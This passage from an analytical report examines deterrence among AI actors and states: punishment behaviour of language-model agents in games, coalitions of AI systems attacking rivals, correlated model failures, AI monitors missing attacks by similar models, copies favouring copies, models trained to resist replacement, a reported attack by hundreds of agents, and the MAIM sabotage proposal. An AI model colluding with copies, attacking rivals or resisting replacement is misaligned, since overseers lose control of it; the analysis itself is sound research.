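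If this is right, third parties are more likely to help the victim of an AI attack when they think they could be defeated quickly too. A third party that trusts its own defences may prefer to let two rivals exhaust each other. But the belief that attacks are fast and decisive also makes striking first more tempting, and if attacks really are that fast, help may arrive too late. A company can refuse to deal with an attacker or take it to court, but it has to rely on a government for armed retaliation, and that government may have its own reasons to leave the task to others.

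### Punishment among language-model agents

An AI system and its owner may differ in whether they would punish an attacker. Experiments with language models have produced conflicting results, and differences in the format of the experiments seem to explain much of the conflict.

Models punish readily when researchers ask them to judge a single case. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared four models with people in a game where players could pay to punish someone for dividing money unfairly. All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models reacted strongly to a split of 16 to 14 and hardly more to one of 20 to 10, and the price of punishing affected them less than it affected people. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) also found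 that several models, acting as outside judges, would give up money to punish an unfair division. A third party that punished regardless of its own losses would be an excellent deterrent, because it would have no reason to leave the punishing to others. But if it punished trivial offences as severely as grave ones, it would also be a danger to other actors.

Results differ in longer games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Agents could join a group whose members had extra tokens for sanctions. A member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give it one.

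Most of the models rewarded far more than they punished. People in the comparison experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while GPT-4o used almost none, Llama-3.3-70B used 0.06, and no model reached 0.9. Llama's agents still contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did, so groups of agents can cooperate without much punishment. But rewards would do little to deter an attacker that expects to gain more by taking control than its rivals could offer.

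Models trained to reason at length often did worse. Agents running on o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of their contributions were at most a quarter of the endowment. Free-riding theory predicts this behavior from a capable, self-interested agent, and it suggests that better reasoning could weaken collective punishment unless developers also train for cooperation. However, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

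Punishment may also fail to change what other agents do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage to a public goods game did not make the agents more cooperative at any model size, although the chance to punish sustains cooperation among people in this kind of game. Deterrence works only if a potential attacker anticipates the penalty and changes its behavior, which these agents apparently did not do.

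Reputation can affect whether models punish, but only under certain instructions. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents with individual personas punished selfish behaviour 65% of the time when others could see their decision and 49% when nobody could. Without personas, they punished every time. Observing agents trusted punishers no more than non-punishers unless prompted to consider their partner's past behaviour. If nobody keeps track of who punished, an agent loses no reputation by not punishing. A developer could correct this with a line of instructions, but could just as easily instruct its agents to ignore any attack on a competitor.

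## How additional actors can weaken deterrence

An additional actor can weaken deterrence more than a bystander that leaves punishment to others, since the bystander at least does not help the attacker. The additional actor may start its own attack, join another actor's, be defeated by the same weapon as the first victim, or tolerate an attack because the attacker is a system like itself.

### More potential attackers

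Some actors will attack regardless of the penalty. An AI system might malfunction, believe that nobody can retaliate against it, or expect its developer to replace it soon and so have nothing to lose. If each actor independently has a 2% chance of being undeterrable, the chance of having at least one such actor is about 10% with five actors and 33% with twenty.

However, extra actors may also deter ordinary attackers, which respond to penalties. In the earlier example, each third party adds 2 units to the expected sanction, and an ordinary attacker holds back if it expects more than 17. Deterring ordinary attackers therefore takes nine third parties, or eleven actors in all. With eleven actors, the chance that at least one is undeterrable is 20%. A twelfth raises that chance to 22% without deterring anyone else, so eleven is the safest number in this example. If third parties free-ride as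 in the volunteer's dilemma, the expected sanction never gets far above 8, which is too low to deter ordinary attackers, and each additional actor only adds risk.

Real attackers differ in how tempted they are, so deterrence would improve gradually as actors joined, but it would have to improve quickly to offset the larger number of potential attackers. Suppose each of five actors has a 10% chance of attacking, made up of 2% that nothing can deter and 8% that a heavier sanction could. The chance that at least one attacks is then 41%. To keep it at 41% with twenty actors, each actor's chance of attacking would have to fall to 2.6%. The sanctions added by the fifteen newcomers would therefore have to prevent more than nine-tenths of the attacks that sanctions can prevent.

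These figures are for attacks anywhere in the world, and the risk to any one actor is different. If an undeterrable actor strikes one victim at random, each actor has about a 2% chance of being hit whether there are five actors or twenty, because the larger group has more targets as well as more attackers. Additional attackers are much more dangerous when a single one can harm everybody, for instance with an engineered disease or by starting a general war.

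The calculation also assumes that the actors' defects are unrelated. If all twenty ran copies of one model, they would share any flaw that made them undeterrable, so the chance of having at least one undeterrable actor would be 2% instead of 33%. But if the model did have such a flaw, all twenty actors would be undeterrable, and nobody would be left to punish them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider increasing the number of AI projects as a way to make a multipolar outcome more likely, because more projects would mean smaller gaps between the leader and its followers. They doubt that this would make people safer on balance, because it would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI and harder to detect and disable dangerous systems.

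### Coalitions that share the spoils

A third party that joins the attacker strengthens the attack and removes the sanction it might have imposed. With five third parties, the expected sanction is 10. If two of them join the attack, the expected sanction falls to 6, and the three attackers can share the damage. If all the actors are equally strong, the attackers' chance of winning rises from 50% to 75% under the ratio form of the contest success function with m = 1.

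Allies that defeat another actor have to divide its data centres and power stations. Each extra partner leaves less for the others, so the coalition has a reason to be no larger than it needs to be to win. But every partner can take a complete copy of the victim's models and research. A coalition that attacks for software loses much less by admitting more members, so predatory coalitions among AI actors could be larger than those among states that fight over land.

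Potential allies may hold back because they worry about what their partners will do next. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem for political factions in 2008. In their model, any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. The survivors can then turn on each other, and no promise to stop is binding.

Suppose three AI actors, A, B and C, have powers of 5, 4 and 3. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. No actor is willing to be the weaker partner, so no pair forms and all three survive.

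Suppose a fourth actor, D, has a power of 10. A, B and C have 12 between them, which is enough to eliminate D. They can attack D without fearing each other, because afterwards they are back in the situation where no pair will form. If A and B then eliminated C, for example, B would be alone with a stronger rival.

A weaker newcomer can also destabilize the peace. If D had a power of 2, some group of three could still eliminate the fourth and then safely stop. When all the actors are almost equally strong, the stable numbers of actors in the model are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A peace among three can therefore break down when a fourth arrives, and ten actors would be reduced to seven.

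The partitions of Poland are a rough historical parallel. Russia, Prussia and Austria began dividing Poland in 1772 and finished in 1795, and all three remained great powers. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland again in 1939, and Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the model's prediction that a coalition of three is safer for its members than a coalition of two.

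Members should fear becoming the next target once one of them is about to become stronger than all the others combined. In the example, B and C are safe from A as long as A's power stays below 7. If A took everything D owned, its power might jump to 15. Uneven growth would have the same effect more slowly. If A's power doubled every month while B's and C's grew by half, A would be stronger than both together within two months. During a fast takeoff, even a coalition of three might not protect its members for long.

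The model leaves out the cost of fighting. A coalition that would lose a lot by eliminating a rival may decide to leave it alone. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that promises aren't binding. If AI systems could make binding agreements, perhaps by inspecting each other's code, A and B could use them to avoid war with each other, but they could also more easily agree to eliminate C and remain at peace afterwards.

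### Systems with the same weaknesses

The attacker in the earlier example had only an 11% chance of defeating all ten rivals because their weaknesses were unrelated. Rivals gain safety from their numbers only to the extent that their weaknesses differ.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that AI systems may be very similar to one another during takeoff. Training an advanced system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that trains one will be able to run many copies. Most organisations will find it cheaper to license that system than to train their own. Some will still train their own, such as a government that does not want to depend on another state's AI. But a failed training run would be so expensive that they will probably copy a method that has already worked.

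Developers will also use the first advanced system to help build its successors, which are likely to resemble it. Hubinger expects that by the time less cautious groups can afford to try a different approach, the leading systems will be far ahead of anything those groups build. He thinks such a takeoff could easily be multipolar, with many organisations using basically the same AI.

Critics replied that systems can share a learning algorithm and still turn out differently, because each organisation adapts its model to its own tasks with its own data. Hubinger answered that adapting a sufficiently general system mostly specifies its task and does not change its goals. But even if the systems' goals differ, an attacker may need only a flaw in something they share, which could be the model, the make of chip or the operating system.

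Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for variety among rivals on the grounds that it makes attacking all of them take longer. Suppose all ten rivals will have their defences ready in 20 weeks, and the attacker needs six weeks to develop a method of attack. If one method works against everybody, the attacker has 14 weeks to spare. If each rival requires a different method and the attacker can develop only one at a time, it will have three ready by week 18, and the other seven rivals will complete their defences before it has a method that works against any of them.

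Real systems would probably be alike in some ways and different in others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all ten rivals have the same flaw, in which case the attacker has an 80% chance of defeating all of them at once. Otherwise, the result against each rival is independent of the others. The attacker's chance of total victory is then about 32%. With twenty rivals it is 25%, and no number of rivals can bring it below 24%. In the earlier case where failure did the attacker little harm, an attack was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 14%. Ten independent rivals would deter that attacker, but no number of rivals would if there were a 30% chance that they all had the same flaw.

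A shared flaw also weakens the threat of punishment, because third parties that the attacker can disable by the same method may be unable to retaliate. But an attacker with the same design has the flaw too, unless it has repaired itself. If it used the method on only one victim, the others might work out what had happened, repair themselves and use the method against the attacker. The attacker therefore has a reason to strike them all at once.

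### Evidence from today's models

Nobody has tested whether one attack could disable several advanced AI actors, but researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

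Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which company made them. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a misleading question will draw many test-takers to the same wrong answer. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed less than expected.

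They also show that this correction can hide blind spots the models share. The difficulty estimates come from the models' own results, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models seemed uncorrelated. The correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies.

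A trick that works on every AI system may exploit a flaw they share, or it may just be hard to resist. An attacker doesn't need to know which, and it makes no difference to the victims. It does matter to anyone deciding how to build AI systems, because variety helps against a shared flaw but may do nothing against a trick that would fool any design.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for the kind of variety that goes with independent failures. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together, since answers that share patterns compress well as a pair. They adjusted for the mix of characters in the text, then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

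The least similar pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar (0.086 against 0.167, where zero is the level expected by chance), but they still failed together more often than chance predicts. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect on their own. The finding is only a correlation across pairs, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether combining dissimilar models makes a larger system more reliable.

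Mistakes in software are closer to what an attacker would exploit, and AI actors may well have their models write their defences. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. The paper also cites evidence that an input designed to fool one model tends to fool others to the extent that they share structure, which points more directly to a common vulnerability.

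It is unclear whether models become more alike as they improve. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that stronger models have more distinct failures when they write programs. On its scale, where zero is the overlap expected by chance, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern in multiple-choice answers.

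AI actors could also make the same errors of judgement. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the three forecasts is only about as good as having 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of the correlation is inevitable, because a real surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the combined forecast of human users on the website Metaculus had about half as much error as the models, which suggests that some of the models' error was avoidable.

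These models are old, and newer ones may forecast better. If the problem persists, AI systems that advise different actors might all overestimate the chance that an attack will succeed, and several actors might then attack at about the same time. Third parties that used such systems to investigate an attack might all blame the same innocent actor.

### Cooperation between copies

A third party might fail to punish an attacker because both run on the same model, even without any loyalty between them. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself. The effect was often largest for models from its own company. An AI monitor that shared an attacker's blind spots might similarly overlook an attack.

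Deliberate favouritism would probably require a system to regard its copies as special. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how easily training could produce this. They trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" means for a language model. Different versions of the dialogues defined it as the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues did not mention what the model wanted or planned to do.

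Before this training, the models identified an exact copy as themselves in less than 1% of answers. Afterwards, the figure was 83% for models trained to identify with their preferences, 80% with their goal, 70% with their weights, 39% with their model family and 0% with the running process.

The training also changed which replacements the models said they would accept. Before training, they approved 47% of the time when a maintainer proposed shutting them down and giving their work to an identical copy. Models trained to identify with something that copies can share approved 74% to 95% of the time. Among models trained to identify with their weights, approval of being replaced by an unrelated system fell from 58% to 18%.

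Hao and Ho used hypothetical questions, so they did not test whether the models would help a copy in a real conflict. But 1,200 short dialogues were enough to create a strong preference for copies, which suggests that a developer could create such a preference by accident.

Other experiments show that copies do not always cooperate. In the public goods games run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the o1-mini agents that contributed so little were free-riding on copies of themselves. In Payne's simulated crises, only one of the 21 games did not involve nuclear weapons, so at least two of the three games between copies of the same model must have involved them. The copies' roles as rival leaders seem to have mattered more than the fact that they were the same model.

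Agents from one developer have also acted together outside such games. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Their similarity may not explain their cooperation, since they were also working in the same setting on related tasks.

AI systems with different designs and separate owners may behave differently than copies of one system do. Each owner has a reason to want its AI to expose attacks by a competitor's AI, and can train it to do so. Hao and Ho's results also suggest that a system's preference for its copies would not extend to a system with an unrelated design. A company could therefore monitor its AI with a rival's model, perhaps using a measure like Tieman and Markou's to find a model that tends to fail in different ways from its own.

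This arrangement would do more to prevent favouritism than to prevent shared mistakes, which are common even among models from different companies. It would also require a choice of different models. If most organisations license the same system, as Hubinger expects, separate ownership will provide little variety.

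## Deterrence between states through threatened sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project can try to sabotage it before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They call it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM.

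### The proposal

Suppose a state learns that its rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger every country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state facing either prospect would sabotage the project rather than wait. They expect that no great power will dare to seek a monopoly, because it can foresee this response.

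Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, even if the rival has not attacked anyone. Because successful sabotage makes the bid fail, MAIM deters more by denial than by punishment.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes what China might do to stop an American project. The mildest option is a cyberattack on a training run or a data centre. Harsher ones include paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and firing missiles at data centres and power supplies. At the extreme, China could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continental United States.

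Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose measures to keep this threat from causing a war. States would agree on an escalation ladder, so that sabotage starts with mild steps and leaves time to negotiate. They would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, and let others verify what their data centres are doing. They would build those data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

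They would also avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as a drastic escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar exposure in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed open to retaliation. Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work should forgo the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing and stop it without missiles. But weaker security would also make the model easier to steal.

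### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a state responds while its rival is still building AI, whereas in a nuclear standoff each side tolerates the other's weapons and responds only if they are used. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also differs from sanctions against an actor that has already attacked somebody, because the saboteur has not yet been harmed and may be wrong about its rival's intentions.

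Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear launch crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who is responsible. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive for it to retaliate, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and are unsure whether it has the other three.

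Replying to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that some of these objections judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that a state can sabotage a project even if it couldn't survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to be able to identify the saboteur, because a government that expects sabotage from anyone has a reason not to start the project. They ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence because it needs to hold only for some years, until states can build something more stable.

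*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that anonymous sabotage can stop a project, but it also says that mild sabotage would warn a rival that it had crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival knows whose line it crossed and that the fire in its data centre was not an accident. A state therefore has to reveal its role to give the warning, which invites retaliation.

### Whether states can see each other's progress

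MAIM requires states to know roughly how far their rivals have progressed. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that they can know this. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but a better algorithm may matter just as much, and satellites can't detect it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

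Arnold also points out that the United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories, some with several sites, and that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spying creates another problem, because agents sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A state that expects sabotage has strong reason to spread false information about how far behind it is.

A state may miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project, such as a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service. False alarms would be common if real bids were rare. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid, and intelligence agencies recognise 90% of real bids but mistake 10% of harmless projects for bids. Out of 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false.

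Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility, for example through chips that verify their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They add that, for now, the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily, and security at most laboratories is lax.

This reply is fair but incomplete. States would spy on and fear each other even without MAIM. But under MAIM, they would also prepare to act on what they find, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. Inspections would help most, and a state would have to accept them before its rival had a reason to panic.

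Detecting a project is also easier than judging what it will lead to. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could have excellent intelligence about an American project and still not recognise the danger in time.

### Thresholds, and how long sabotage works

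Even with good information, a state has to decide when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this kind of regime needs a threshold of progress that states can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. The threshold that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

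Delaney calls this threshold fuzzy. A developer may hand over its research to AI gradually, without any single step looking like a reason for war. *Salami-slicing* is when a state deliberately takes steps too small to provoke its rival. David Abecassis of MIRI also objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it proves shorter, states could choose an earlier threshold. They also deny that deterrence requires precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody has defined exactly when a NATO country would shoot down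 a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably intrude more often if it were sure that no NATO country would ever do so.

Vague threats work better against acts that people already recognise as hostile. A pilot who enters foreign airspace knows it is an offence, even if the penalty is uncertain, but a data centre manager who starts a larger training run is doing ordinary business. Until governments agree that some kinds of AI development threaten others, a vague threshold for sabotage is easy to misunderstand.

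Sabotage also has to delay a project long enough to matter. Delaney counts a delay of at least six months as success. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could achieve this because training depends on expensive hardware in a few places, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. But Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that future projects might run underground or across many small sites.

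Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average, so sabotage that delayed American projects by six months would nearly erase the United States' lead. That would protect China from domination but also give it a chance to get ahead. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own, and to be more willing to compromise if China accepts limits too.

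### Why a state might race anyway

In a commentary for the research organisation RAND criticising MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter states at all. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 units and must spend 5 units to attempt it, and sabotage would stop the attempt 90% of the time. The attempt is worth 10 − 5 = 5 units on average, while not trying is worth 0. To deter this state, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time, or do harm beyond the loss of the project. If successful sabotage also did 10 units of other damage, the attempt would be worth 5 − 9 = −4 units on average.

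Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. In the example, protection that cost another 10 would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of successful sabotage below 80%. If the state spent the money and refused to negotiate, others would also learn that its intentions were hostile. Since the threat would apply mainly to especially dangerous methods, such as recursion, the state might choose a safer one.

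### Credible threats and escalation

The RAND commentators' other main objection is that a state may not dare to carry out its threat. As Mazarr restates their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and either would start a war on uncertain intelligence if it tried. The threat would also expire once a state reached superintelligence, because that state could then prevent an attack. Each side would therefore watch the other with near paranoia, in what the commentators called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

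Lesser attacks carry risks too. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as evidence that vague deterrence works. If vague deterrence does work, it would also deter China from the cyberattacks that MAIM depends on.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage a form of self-defence, because the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. They expect governments to accept this view as they come to understand the stakes, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may accept it, but one that considers sabotage justified could still fear war, because an American president whose country's data centres had been attacked might not agree that the United States was the aggressor.

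Delaney has estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is sensitive to these guesses. It would be 39% if each were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower.

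Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, instead of threatening sabotage. They would also disperse, harden and duplicate their facilities so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Both proposals conflict with MAIM, under which states would leave such facilities exposed.

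Which advice is better depends largely on how suddenly a lead in AI could turn into dominance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks its discoveries will take years to become factories and weapons. If so, no state will face a sudden choice between war and submission, and stronger defences are reassuring. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. In that case, a fortified project would terrify its rivals and give them a reason to strike before the fortifications were complete.

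### A race that catastrophe does not slow

If superintelligence might destroy everyone, states could be expected to hold back even without the threat of sabotage. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. In this model, two states race to deploy an AI system. Deploying it costs I. With probability π, the system is aligned and the state that deployed it gains V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

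Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state should deploy first whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back is safe as long as its rival does too, so waiting is worth about zero. If π now stands for the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, and D for the damage from retaliation, a first strike is worthwhile only when V is above

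(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here the damage does matter. The table gives both thresholds for I = 5 and D = 100.

| π | Prize needed to deploy AI first | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 950 |

With these payoffs, the last column also gives the prize above which deploying the AI would be worthwhile if there were no rival. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. For example, if π is 0.5 and the prize is 60, deploying first is worth −25, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −50. A larger catastrophe widens this region because it raises the upper threshold without changing the lower one.

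The incentive is even stronger for a state that trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40%. Deploying first then reduces the expected damage by 10, more than the cost of 5, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe.

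The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state does not. In the example with a prize of 60, each state would get 0 if both waited, which is better than −25, so a state confident that its rival would wait should wait too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a model for RAND. As Tan describes it, mutual restraint is stable in that model once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model covers the period before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each state takes its rival's acceleration for granted.

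Whether a catastrophe deters states therefore depends on what they believe about each other, and verification could change those beliefs. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both states are far from winning. Near the end, however, a state that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system of its own, so Tan would combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. With π at 0.5, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize to close the suicide region. That is a large share, and nobody could then compel the winner to hand it over.

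Tan's model does not include sabotage, but it is easy to add. Suppose each state can stop the other's project with probability s, and a project that fails in this way harms nobody else. The prize needed to deploy first rises from I/π to

I / ((1 − s)π)

With π at 0.5, the prize above which a state would race rises from 10 to 20 if sabotage works half the time, and to 100 if it works nine times in ten. To stop a race for a prize of 60, sabotage would have to work more than 83% of the time. So MAIM could restrain states where the fear of catastrophe does not, but only if sabotage is very reliable. Even then, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision.

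### What nuclear arsenals protect

Tan gives two reasons why an AI race lacks the protection of a nuclear standoff. The loser could not strike back, because the winner would dominate it in every field. And if the AI turned out to be misaligned, waiting would not have saved anyone.

The claim that the loser could not strike back is doubtful for states that have nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can disconnect their weapons' control systems from all outside networks, and an attempt to block all the launchers physically, for instance with tiny drones, would probably miss some, so dozens of warheads might survive. Hendrycks and Khoja are less confident, and suggest superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, through much better missile defences and other weapons.

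Disarming an entire arsenal is very hard if each weapon has to be disabled separately. An attacker with a 99% chance of disabling each of 500 warheads would have less than a 1% chance of disabling them all. Even at 99.9%, it would have only about a 61% chance. But as with AI systems that share a flaw, one weakness in the command system could disable the whole arsenal at once. Missile defences would also give the attacker a second chance to stop any warhead it failed to disable.

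Partial success could make the attack more tempting, though it would still not be safe, since a handful of warheads could kill millions of people. In the table, raising the chance of a disarming strike from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the prize needed to justify the attack from 950 to 17. A nuclear power that saw this coming might also use its weapons, or threaten to, while they still worked. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

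As long as a state's nuclear arsenal survives, the state can credibly threaten to use it against an invader. The same threat is much less credible when a rival is ahead in science or slowly taking over the state's export markets, because carrying it out would invite the state's own destruction. Nuclear weapons therefore limit what a leading state can do with superintelligence more than they discourage it from building it. The result could be a multipolar world in which one state is far richer and more influential than the others but cannot conquer them.

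This would also reduce the pressure to race in Tan's model, since coming second would no longer mean losing everything. If surviving as an independent state were worth 40% of the prize, the prize needed to justify deploying first would rise from 10 to 50 when π is 0.5. But nuclear arsenals don't address Tan's other reason. A misaligned AI may have no cities to threaten, and retaliating against the country that built it would only add to the damage. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would get no protection.

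### More states able to sabotage

MAIM is usually described as a contest between the United States and China. If other states could also sabotage a bid for dominance, the bid would be less likely to succeed. Suppose each state has a 50% chance of stopping it, independently of the others. Two saboteurs would stop it 75% of the time, and five would stop it 97% of the time. In the extended version of Tan's model, with π at 0.5, the prize needed to justify deploying first rises to 20 with one saboteur and to 320 with five.

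Each state might leave the sabotage to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If a state would lose only 2% as much from carrying out sabotage as it would gain from stopping the bid, the chance that none of five states acts is less than 1%. If sabotage carries a serious risk of nuclear war and the state would lose half as much as it would gain, that chance is 42%. Extra saboteurs therefore add much more to deterrence when mild sabotage would work than when only missiles would.

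False alarms also become more likely as more states are able to sabotage AI projects. If each state independently has a 5% chance of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the project has a 23% chance of being attacked when there are five such states, and 40% when there are ten. The states most willing to act might also be the least careful. Delaney thinks Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. A state without large AI projects also has none to lose to sabotage in return, though it could still face other kinds of retaliation.

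A 2026 proposal for *multi-sovereign deterrence* would build such a group deliberately. An international organisation would control the computing power needed for advanced AI, and both it and every member state would have significant means of deterring a breakout. The members' deterrent addresses a serious weakness of central control, since the organisation could otherwise become the dominant power itself. But if any member could shut down the shared project, it could also threaten to do so to win concessions. The organisation would need a rule for deciding when sabotage was legitimate, and requiring a vote would bring back the trade-off between paralysis and false alarms.

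The contrary argument is that restraint becomes harder as advanced AI spreads, because every additional state that can build a dangerous system must also agree to hold back and let others check. If each state has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, two will both keep it 90% of the time, but ten will all keep it only 60% of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have the same worry about a larger number of AI projects. Tan finds that a shared catastrophe still cancels out of each state's decision when there are many players, so adding states does not make them more cautious about it.

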